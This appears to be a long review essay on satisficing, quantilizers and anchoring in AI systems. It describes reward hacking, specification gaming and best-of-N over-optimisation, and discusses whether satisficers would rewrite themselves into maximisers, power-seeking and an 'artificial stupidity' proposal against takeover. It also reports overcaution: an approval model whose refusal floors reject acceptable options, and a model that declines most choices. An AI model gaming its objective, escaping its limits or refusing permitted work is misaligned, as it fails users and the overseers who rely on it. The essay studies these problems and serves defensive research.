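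The problem is much smaller when the task itself sets the target. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a cloud service that has promised to answer 99 per cent of requests within a time limit and retailers that aim to have products in stock 90 to 95 per cent of the time. An animal that must find food every second day to survive has a target of 0.5. In such cases nobody has to guess where the two best rewards lie, because the target is the actual goal. These examples assume that the reward measures the right thing. The next section examines the separate argument that satisficing protects against a wrong objective. But Reverdy and colleagues call the choice of target an open problem for an agent that wants as much reward as possible and uses one only as a shortcut, and later methods have solved only part of it.

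### Stopping a language model's reasoning

A language model that reasons at length before answering also needs a rule for when to stop. A satisficing system can produce a provisional answer at intervals, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and stop reasoning once the estimate passes a threshold. A system that generates several answers can stop once enough of them agree. Both rules use less computation on easy questions than on hard ones. Stopping early can even improve accuracy when further reasoning would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

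The bandit guarantees do not carry over to this use. In a bandit problem rewards keep arriving, so the system soon learns if an option is worse than it looked. A model that is reasoning about a question usually gets no reward until it has answered, so the system has only an estimate to compare with the threshold. If it stops at an estimated 90 per cent chance of being right, but such answers are right only 70 per cent of the time, nothing in the stopping rule will correct the error. Developers can set the threshold by checking the estimates against questions with known answers, though the check holds only for similar questions. They also need to limit the total length of the reasoning, because on some questions the estimate will never reach the threshold.

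## Satisficing when the objective itself is flawed

The argument for satisficing so far has been that it reduces search. Another argument applies even when search takes no time or computation. Designers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they give the machine a proxy, a score that tracks the real goal most of the time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases where the proxy failed. A program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, because that scored more than finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were evolved to move fast grew large legs and then fell over.

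When a system scores well on a flawed objective without doing what its designers intended, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that it results from optimising a proxy with a capable model, whatever the training choices. A machine that settles for a good score might avoid some reward hacking, because the proxy is often wrong at the most extreme scores.

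### Why the top score is suspect

Suppose a company tests job applicants whose true ability averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. The best of 100 test scores averages about 85, but the applicant who earned it has a true ability of only about 68. The score overstates that applicant's ability, but the top scorer is still the right person to hire. With 1,000 applicants, the best score averages 96 and the top scorer's true ability averages 73. A satisficing employer who hired the first applicant to score above 70 would get someone with a true ability of about 63, so ordinary noise is no reason to satisfice.

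Rare, large errors are different. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose 999 in 1,000 trading plans are harmless, with profits spread evenly between 0 and 100. The remaining plan makes 200 but crashes the market, causing 1,000 of damage that the program doesn't count. The program draws some plans at random and picks the most profitable.

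| Plans drawn | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Average profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 10 | 92 | 1% | 82 |
| 100 | 109 | 9.5% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 163 | 63% | −469 |

Selection helps a great deal in small amounts but becomes disastrous in large ones. The harm can't be detected from the profit figures, because they rise all the way down the table.

Developers use the same procedure with language models, where it is called best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers, and a reward model, trained to predict human ratings, picks one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward too hard must worsen true performance. It also offers HedgeTune, a method for finding how hard to optimize, and this kind of hedging beat ordinary best-of-N in its experiments. Sriraman and Block (2026),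 in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged answers by how often they would win a head-to-head comparison. Best-of-N was still open to reward hacking by that measure, but they found a simple variant that provably eliminates reward hacking.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more general remedy in 2015, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people do in the same situation. It ranks those actions by the proxy score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to things people might do.

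The guarantee takes two lines. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies each surviving probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that the score leaves out, and h is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a).

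The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the people it learned from, however badly the designer chose the score. The results below are for the trading example, with the random draw of plans as the trusted distribution.

| q | Average profit | Average damage | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 10 | 86 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |

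Compared with imitation, q = 0.1 nearly doubles the profit and multiplies the damage by ten. Compared with a maximiser, which would always choose the crash plan, it gives up about half the profit and avoids 99 per cent of the damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the risk setting as a knob that seems to improve performance until a "possibly sudden" failure. Here the failure comes somewhere between 0.1 and 0.01, and a designer who doesn't know how common crash plans are can't find it from the profits.

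Carey restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilizing when the hidden effects can only be harmful. If a strategy is much more likely than people to take some action, that action might carry all the hidden harm. But Carey also shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating people keeps a guarantee, because people may do some low-scoring things whose unmeasured benefits make up for harm elsewhere, and a quantilizer drops them.

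The bound also weakens quickly if the machine quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three actions can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it is when people act. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them.

### How quantilizers have done in tests

Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, though its job was to travel without falling. In the third, a pinball game, trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points the designer did not want. The trusted distributions were recordings of people playing, 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate only the recordings with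 the highest scores.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Small samples may be part of the reason, since 1 per cent of 380 recordings is about four games. Most of the protection in these tests came from copying people rather than from selecting the best recordings.

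In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. Their quantilizing agent picks at random among the situations that show a high enough reward. Suppose 100 situations show a reward of at least 0.8, but five of those readings are false and the true reward there is zero. The agent averages a true reward of at least 0.76, while a maximiser that goes to the highest reading gets nothing if that reading is false. Everitt and colleagues concluded that quantilizing may sacrifice a lot of observed reward but often gain true reward. The gain depends on only a small share of the high readings being false.

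Finding a distribution to trust is the harder problem. The guarantee is relative to that distribution, so a quantilizer trained on careless people can be up to 1/q times as careless as they are. It also can't choose an action that nobody in the distribution would take, which limits its use for tasks that people do badly. An author of a proposal for risk-averse AI, replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, said that training a quantilizer at all is an open problem. Carey's networks show that a rough version is easy to build, but it may be wrong about the rare actions that the guarantee is meant to cover.

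### Thresholds for a language model's answers

A language model's answers have to meet several standards at once. The common method maximises a weighted sum of scores from several reward models. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade and colleagues (2025) drew on Simon to propose maximising one reward while the others only have to reach a threshold.

The researchers first checked whether harmlessness has a meaningful "good enough" level. Zephyr-7B-β wrote 20 answers to each prompt in a set from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and a reward model scored them between −36 and 0. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless.

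Their method, SITAlign, steers the model as it writes, with no retraining. At each step it takes the ten likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates what rewards the finished answer would earn after each. It then picks a token with probability proportional to

original probability × exp[(main reward + λ₂ × second reward + …) / β].

The number β controls how far the answer may stray from what the model would otherwise have written. Each λ measures how strongly the method must favor a reward to meet its threshold, and is zero if the threshold isn't binding. Computing the λs exactly at every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them with a formula.

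Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with MOD, a leading method that maximises a weighted total. Each of the three tasks had a main standard and a threshold for a secondary one: helpfulness and harmlessness (on PKU-SafeRLHF), helpfulness and humour (on Anthropic's HH dataset), and summary quality and faithfulness (on Summarize-from-Feedback). They set each threshold so that GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as a baseline model's half the time on the secondary standard. SITAlign beat MOD on the main standard in all three tasks, by 22.3 per cent in the first and about 10 per cent in the second. MOD did better on the secondary standards.

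That last result makes the 22.3 per cent figure less impressive, because MOD was optimising for something that earned SITAlign no extra credit. The formula above is itself a weighted total. SITAlign adds a way to recalculate the weights from a threshold at each token, and a threshold is easier for a user to state than a weight. Raising the harmlessness threshold reduced helpfulness and, after a point, brought little more harmlessness, which does support stopping at "enough".

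The thresholds can still be gamed. In the check, GPT-4 judged ordinary answers, but SITAlign favours the most helpful answers that pass. Suppose that 10 per cent of passing answers are harmful, and that these look the most helpful because they answer dangerous questions in full. A system that picks the most helpful-looking of 20 passing answers will then choose a harmful one 88 per cent of the time, because that is how often the 20 include at least one. Picking a passing answer at random would keep the figure at 10 per cent. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether their approach reduces over-optimisation. It has no obvious way of doing so for the main reward, which it still maximises.

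In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version for approving the actions of software agents. Their small model, bartleby-1.2, scores each proposed action on four goals and compares the scores with aspiration levels. If no action meets every level, it lowers the level of one designated goal. But some levels have a floor, and if every action falls below a floor, the model refuses them all. In 74 moral dilemmas where every option was unacceptable, it refused 96 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained on the same material without the levels.

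The floors reduced accuracy in milder dilemmas. In 370 cases where one option was acceptable, bartleby-1.2 chose correctly only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the comparison model. With a floor of 3, an estimate of 2.7 for both options was enough to trigger a refusal. A model can also learn to refuse without aspiration levels. In 80 computer-security cases with only destructive options, a plain model with an added "refuse" option also refused every time. Unlike bartleby-1.2, it could not adjust when an operator changed the priorities or the floors, but a version that had the operator's policy in its prompt could. That version scored 78 per cent on one set of tests, where bartleby-1.2 scored 83 per cent, and 85.5 per cent on another, where bartleby-1.2 scored 81.5 per cent.

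### Agents with a target range

SITAlign and most satisficers assume that more of the measured quantity never does harm. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed agents that don't assume this. The user specifies a set of acceptable totals, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent must keep the expected totals inside that set.

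At each step the agent may choose almost any action, as long as it balances that action with others to meet its target on average. If the target is 10 and the preferred action leads to an expected total of 12, the agent can take it two thirds of the time and otherwise take one that leads to 6. It then works out a new target for the next situation. Dima and colleagues prove that this method meets any achievable target if the agent's model of the environment is correct. Because many actions are acceptable, the agent can choose cautiously, for instance by staying close to a default policy or avoiding situations from which it could cause great disorder.

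An expected total of 10 guarantees little about the actual total, since an even gamble between 0 and 20 has the same average. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce variation in the total. Their numerical experiments, on small random environments, measured how much computation the method needs. Whether these agents cause less harm than maximisers when the measures are wrong remains to be tested.

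### Whether a satisficer would stay one

All these designs assume that the machine keeps to its rule. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, doubted that a satisficer would keep to its rule if it could rewrite itself. Armstrong's satisficer accepts any option that brings its expected utility to a set level. A maximiser of the same utility would achieve at least as much on average, so the satisficer can reach that level by becoming a maximiser or building one. Its rule doesn't forbid this, and it may even be the easiest way, because the maximiser then does the planning.

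A commenter, BruceyB, described a case where a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. A game show contestant who wants an expected nine paperclips faces a coin toss. If the contestant loses, it gets eight. If it wins, it is offered nine, which it can refuse in order to get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so its expected total is exactly nine. Others replied that an agent that chose whole strategies, rather than one move at a time, could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser, though if several strategies met the target, it could still choose among them by some other rule.

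Another commenter proposed putting the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The agent would then gain nothing by changing. Armstrong answered that this agent is just a maximiser with bounded utility, and might keep counting its paperclips obsessively to be surer it has enough.

The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, which is less than the title claims. What it does depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. A quantilizer does specify this. If trusted people would release an unrestrained maximiser in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 based on their actions would do so in at most one out of 100,000. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer still has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. Turner and Tadepalli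 (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, include quantilizers in a wider argument that many kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power. However, their version samples from a uniform distribution, which lacks the restraint that a distribution of trusted human actions is supposed to provide.

### Artificial stupidity

Another option is to make the machine less capable, since a capable one might get around a modest goal. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed holding an artificial general intelligence to roughly human limits by restricting its memory, slowing its processing and forbidding it to change its own code. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the machine could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia. Today's leading language models are far larger than 10 gigabytes.

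They also listed 14 human biases to build in. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things will take, would stop the machine from planning a successful takeover. Status quo bias would make it favour leaving things as they are, and confirmation bias would make it keep finding reasons to help people.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy did not test the biases experimentally, and several could just as easily do harm. Confirmation bias protects bad beliefs as well as good ones. A machine that underestimates difficulties might attempt something reckless that a better planner would have given up. They concede that biases can lead to irrational behaviour and need caution, that a machine under such tight limits may not be generally intelligent, and that the approach cannot produce a safe superintelligence. Quantilizers come with a bound on the harm they add, but for the 14 biases there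 is so far only a guess about whether each would increase or reduce harm.

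## Anchoring: starting from a given value and adjusting too little

A designer who builds anchoring into an AI system can use a short formula to determine whether it will reduce errors or add to them.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel to give each person an arbitrary number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than that number. Each person then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

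People also anchor on values they work out for themselves. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from that result, but not far enough.

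### The process and the effect

Psychologists use "anchoring" for both the process of adjusting from a starting value and the pull of an estimate toward a number, even an irrelevant one. The wheel experiment shows that pull, but not that people were adjusting. Considering whether the percentage might be 65 could instead bring to mind facts that fit a high figure. People might also take the question as a hint, since someone who asks whether a figure is above 65 usually has a reason for choosing that number.

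When asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, many Americans start from 212°F, the figure at sea level, and adjust downward. Rewards for accuracy make people adjust further from starting points they thought of themselves, like this one, but usually make no difference when the experimenter supplies the number. This gave psychologists a reason to doubt that adjustment explained both kinds of anchoring.

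For machines, only the process of starting from a given value and adjusting it is worth copying. A program can save work by starting from last month's solution, but it gains nothing from being pulled toward a random number in its input.

### Why stopping early can make sense

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) argues that people adjust too little because adjusting takes time. In its model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to the estimate. If the change makes the estimate more plausible, given what the person knows, they accept it. Otherwise, they accept it with a probability equal to the new value's plausibility divided by the old one's. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects the estimate. But each step takes time, so the person takes the number of steps that minimises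 the expected penalty for error plus the penalty for time spent.

Each step removes roughly a constant share of the remaining bias. After t steps, the average estimate is approximately

rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × correct value,

where r is the share of the bias that survives one step.

Suppose a person starts from an anchor 40 units from the correct value, each step of adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the time for one step is worth 2 units of error. The first step closes 8 units and the seventh closes 2.1. An eighth would close only 1.7, less than the 2 units its time is worth, so the person should stop after seven steps, with 8.4 units left. If the time for a step is worth 4 units, the person should stop after four steps, with 16.4 units left.

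Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to a 1995 experiment in which people compared 15 quantities with a low or a high number before estimating them. On average, estimates made after the high number and after the low number differed by 48 per cent of the gap between the two numbers, and the model gave 53 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers had chosen the step size and the penalty for time to match the data. The model also predicted fairly well which questions would produce the most anchoring, with a correlation of 0.62.

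Its explanation of the puzzle about rewards is more impressive. The researchers found that people know less about the quantities for which experimenters supply anchors. When a wide range of values seems about equally plausible, extra steps move the estimate back and forth without making progress. Using settings fitted to other questions, the model predicted that adjustment from supplied anchors would stay at about 44 per cent of the distance when people were rewarded. As predicted, rewards did not increase people's adjustment.

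The model did worse on a later experiment. It predicted that rewards would reduce anchoring by 42 per cent, but the actual reduction was 8 per cent. To get even this prediction, the researchers had to assume that people made 5 adjustments without a reward and 1,000 with one. So the model explains the direction of these effects better than their size.

The same team tested the central idea more directly in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). In the first experiment, 24 people predicted when a bus would leave after seeing its timetable and ten earlier departures. The researchers varied whether participants lost points for taking time and for making errors. The table shows how far people moved from their estimated starting point toward the correct answer.

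| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high. A second experiment, with supplied anchors, found the same pattern. The percentages probably overstate the anchoring, because the departures were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the departures did. But this randomness doesn't explain why adjustment changed with the payoffs.

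These results support stopping early when further thought would take a lot of time or computation. This doesn't apply to programs that can finish a calculation easily, but many can't. The team's earlier paper, *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (2012), showed that a sampling algorithm can support reasonably accurate decisions long before its starting point stops influencing the result. Lieder and colleagues add that other step-by-step methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, also have diminishing returns.

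### When an anchor improves an estimate

An anchor can be useful even when computation is free, as the bakery owner's guess of 90 was when records were few. That forecast gave the guess a weight of one half. With any weight, the rule is

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × average of the data,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Let d be the distance between the anchor and the truth, and V the variance of the data's average. The anchor adds a constant error of wd, and the data add a variance of (1 − w)²V, so

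expected squared error = w²d² + (1 − w)²V.

Without the anchor, the expected squared error is V. The anchor therefore helps if w²d² is less than V − (1 − w)²V, which equals w(2 − w)V. Dividing by w² gives the condition

d² < V(2 − w)/w.

This assumes that the data's average is unbiased and that the designer chose the anchor without looking at the same data. If w = 0.2 and V = 1, the right-hand side is 9, so the anchor helps if it is off by less than 3.

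| Anchor off by | Squared error at w = 0.2 | Best possible weight | Squared error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The best weight is V/(V + d²), which is never zero, so in principle even a poor anchor deserves a little weight. But a designer who knew d would also know that the truth was one of two values, and would hardly need the data. In practice the designer has to judge how far off such anchors usually are, for example by checking how well last year's figures would have predicted this year's.

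The formula also shows why the wheel of fortune is a bad anchor. The two groups' estimates differed by 20 when their anchors differed by 55, which implies a weight of about 0.36. If a person's unaided guess has a standard error of 10 percentage points, then V = 100, and at that weight the anchor helps only if its squared error averages less than 450. A number drawn evenly from 0 to 100 has an average squared error of at least 833, whatever the truth is, so it does harm on average, though it will sometimes land close enough to help.

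As in the bakery example, a weight that suits a small sample is too high for a large one, but the weight can shrink as data arrive. Suppose a single observation has a variance of 10, so V = 1 after ten observations, and the anchor is off by 4. In the last column below, the anchor counts as 2.5 extra observations, so its weight is 2.5/(2.5 + n) after n real ones.

| Observations | Squared error of plain average | With anchor at fixed weight 0.2 | With anchor at shrinking weight |
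|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

With a fixed weight, the error can never fall below 0.64, however much data the program collects. A shrinking weight makes a bad anchor a temporary problem, so it is safer when data will keep arriving and the quantity isn't changing.

### Standard methods with the same form

Machine learning already uses this kind of pull under other names. One version is a penalty. If a program minimises

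(estimate − data average)² + λ × (estimate − anchor)²,

the result is the mixture above with w = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.25 gives a weight of 0.2. The same kind of penalty can pull a regression's weights toward those of a heuristic such as tallying.

A warm start begins training from an earlier solution. In the simplest case, with one parameter and a squared-error loss, the parameter's value after t steps of gradient descent is rᵗ × start + (1 − rᵗ) × best fit, the same formula as in the psychological model. If there is only one best solution and training runs until it converges, the starting point affects only how long training takes. A neural network has many solutions that fit about equally well, so its starting point can affect the result even after long training.

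Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, and B earns one more unit of reward. Without a penalty, training pushes the model toward always giving B. With the usual penalty, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy gives B 23 per cent of the time at a penalty weight of 1 and 94 per cent at a weight of 0.2. The anchor here is a set of probabilities, so the formula for d doesn't carry over directly, but the tradeoff is similar. The penalty helps if the reward is less trustworthy than the reference model, and otherwise it limits real improvement.

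*Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) measures this trade-off in a program that corrects another model's confidence scores, using an "anchoring loss" to penalise departures from the initial scores. Averaged over four datasets, the corrected scores ranked answers best when the penalty's weight was about 0.03, while two measures of the accuracy of the probabilities were best at about 0.1 to 0.15. Larger weights generally made all three worse, although a fourth measure, of how well confidence matched the actual success rate, stayed better. The researchers chose 0.1 as a compromise. The best weight therefore depends on what the scores are for as well as how good the initial scores are.

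None of the standard methods came from the psychology of anchoring. Statisticians developed shrinkage to reduce estimation error, and warm starts are an old way to save computing time. Lieder and colleagues instead borrowed from statistics, modeling human adjustment as a sampling algorithm that statisticians had used since 1970. The resemblance between these methods and anchoring shows that anchoring can be a sound procedure, but their success is not evidence that copying people improves machines.

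*AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, does take its formula from research on people. Human managers tend to order too close to average demand, and the formula describes this as

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand),

where α measures the strength of the anchoring. If average demand is 100, the best order is 140 and α is 0.5, the manager orders 120. But the formula serves to measure a fault. It compares the manager with the best order, which has no sampling noise for an anchor to reduce, so any α above zero makes the order worse.

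Some machine learning methods use the word "anchor" for something other than the human bias. In contrastive learning, an anchor is an example that the program compares with a similar example and a dissimilar one. In one method for explaining a classifier's decisions, anchors are conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same. Neither method pulls an estimate toward a starting value. The "anchor boxes" of image recognition are closer to the bias, because the network starts from preset rectangles and predicts how to adjust each one to fit an object, but those adjustments aren't necessarily too small.

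### Anchoring that nobody designed

Language models show the effect even though no one chose an anchor or a weight for them. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examined the probabilities that six open models gave to possible answers, and found that anchor numbers in the prompt mostly shifted those probabilities toward the anchor, by amounts that varied widely between models. According to a review of earlier work in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a model's confident wrong answer can stay unchanged while an uncertain correct one shifts toward the anchor. People who are less certain also anchor more. Giving more weight to outside information when unsure is reasonable, but only if the information is relevant to the question.

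*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models treat an anchor differently when the prompt says it came from an unrelated random-number generator than when it says it came from a reliable source. The anchors for 50 factual questions were 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5, so if the answer was 300, the model was given 450 or 200. Jhang's anchoring index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the estimates differ by the same ratio as the anchors.

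For the random numbers, the index was about 0.95 in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's estimates after the high anchor were typically more than twice those after the low one. The index was only 0.04 in gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and was also small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A check for models that knew the answers had already flagged GPT-6.1 Sol, so its low index may reflect knowledge of these facts more than resistance to anchors. Jhang also cites conflicting earlier results. Some researchers found less anchoring in larger models and those trained to reason, while others found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to ignore the anchor.

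### When the anchor is the first search result

The order of search results can anchor an agent that searches for information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested this with ten models and 1,000 fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. Because the names and events were invented, the models could not answer from memory. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. In the main anchoring test, three documents in each world supported the right answer and two supported a wrong one.

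In the active condition, the agent could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. The first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral document. The researchers changed only whether the right or the wrong answer's document came first. In the passive condition, the model had no tools and received all five relevant documents in full, with one supporting either the right or a wrong answer first and the others shuffled.

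The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first, and how often the model declined to choose in the active condition.

| Model | Active search | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose (active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
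| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |

Order had a clear effect on nine of the ten models during active search. Fable 5 gave so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect was unclear. When all the evidence was supplied, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

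The contrast does not prove that searching itself causes anchoring. A model given all five documents sees three that support one answer and two that support another. An agent that spends its three calls on one search and the two competing documents sees one for each answer, so it may be using the search order only to break a tie. There is also some reason to prefer the top result, since real search engines try to put the best source first. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions differ in the evidence available and do not treat them as equally difficult. But an agent that reports the top result as the answer without mentioning the conflict still gives its user false confidence.

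GLM-5's small effect is less reassuring than it looks, because the model declined to choose in 89 per cent of active trials. Even when it was given all the evidence, it was cautious and answered correctly in only 60 or 73 of 200 trials, depending on which document came first. These figures are also not fixed properties of the models, because the size of the effect depends on the search interface. Opus 5's effect was 7 points in one earlier version of the test and 36 in another.

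The models went wrong at different stages. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 trials and gave the wrong answer in none of them. When it didn't open the right document, it gave the wrong answer in 43 per cent of trials. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of them. Reading more might therefore help Opus 5, but MiniMax M2.5 needs to change how it weighs what it reads.

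### Earlier work as a starting point

Xiao and Yu also tested for a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already put into it. They gave each agent a record of ten searches that had followed a false trail. For a question about the organisation founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials, these searches had looked into the event's organising committee. The agent could then make 12 tool calls. The researchers counted an agent as switching strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

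A long record might distract an agent whatever it contains, so the comparison was with a neutral record of the same length and format. With the neutral record, every model tested except Qwen3-Next switched every time. The false trail reduced switching by these amounts:

| Model | Reduction in switching (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 |
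| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 |

Fable 5 is missing because its safety filter rejected the invented records. Qwen3-Next switched in all trials without a record, in 87 per cent with the neutral record and in 23.5 per cent with the false trail. The false trail had no effect on MiniMax M2.5, the model most affected by the order of results. A model's susceptibility to one kind of starting point is therefore a poor guide to its susceptibility to another.

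Xiao and Yu's agents seem to have continued from where the record left off. This is closer to insufficient adjustment than to reluctance to waste an investment, so "sunk cost" may be the wrong name for it. In people, the sunk cost effect comes partly from feeling responsible for a failing choice, but Xiao and Yu found no detectable difference between calling the earlier work the agent's own and calling it someone else's.

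A user's guess can also act as a starting point. In a further test, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no detectable loss for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Luna included the suggested name in 79 per cent of its searches, compared with 14 per cent when the user made no suggestion, and it found opposing evidence much less often. Trust in the user could produce the same pattern, so the test doesn't isolate anchoring.

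### Remedies

Averaging a person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy, so averaging a model's estimates might reduce anchoring. Jhang asked models for five estimates in one response, each with a weight, and averaged them. This cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. The five estimates are not independent, since the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context, and averaging cannot remove an anchor that has shifted all five in the same direction.

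In trials where the user had suggested a wrong answer, Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 40 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 30 for both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5. It fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though the model opened opposing evidence more often. GLM-5 improved while opening hardly any more opposing evidence. The instruction is worth trying, but developers need to check its effect on final answers, because the number of sources an agent opens can be a misleading measure of whether the instruction helped.

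Another approach is to vary the anchor. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies software agents that negotiate over a mobile network's resources. Replacing fixed starting proposals with random ones doubled the energy saved, to a peak of 25 per cent, without breaking the limits on delay. Agents can still adjust too little from a random start, but the error varies between negotiations, which lets them reach agreements that a fixed start would have prevented.

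Chergui and colleagues also gave old memories less weight and made past failures more prominent. In a separate negotiation task, agents with this memory had a fifth of the delay of agents with no memory and saved about 40 per cent more energy. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting bias, because an ordinary memory might have helped too. The discounting here applies to old memories, whereas the shrinking weight described earlier applies to the anchor.

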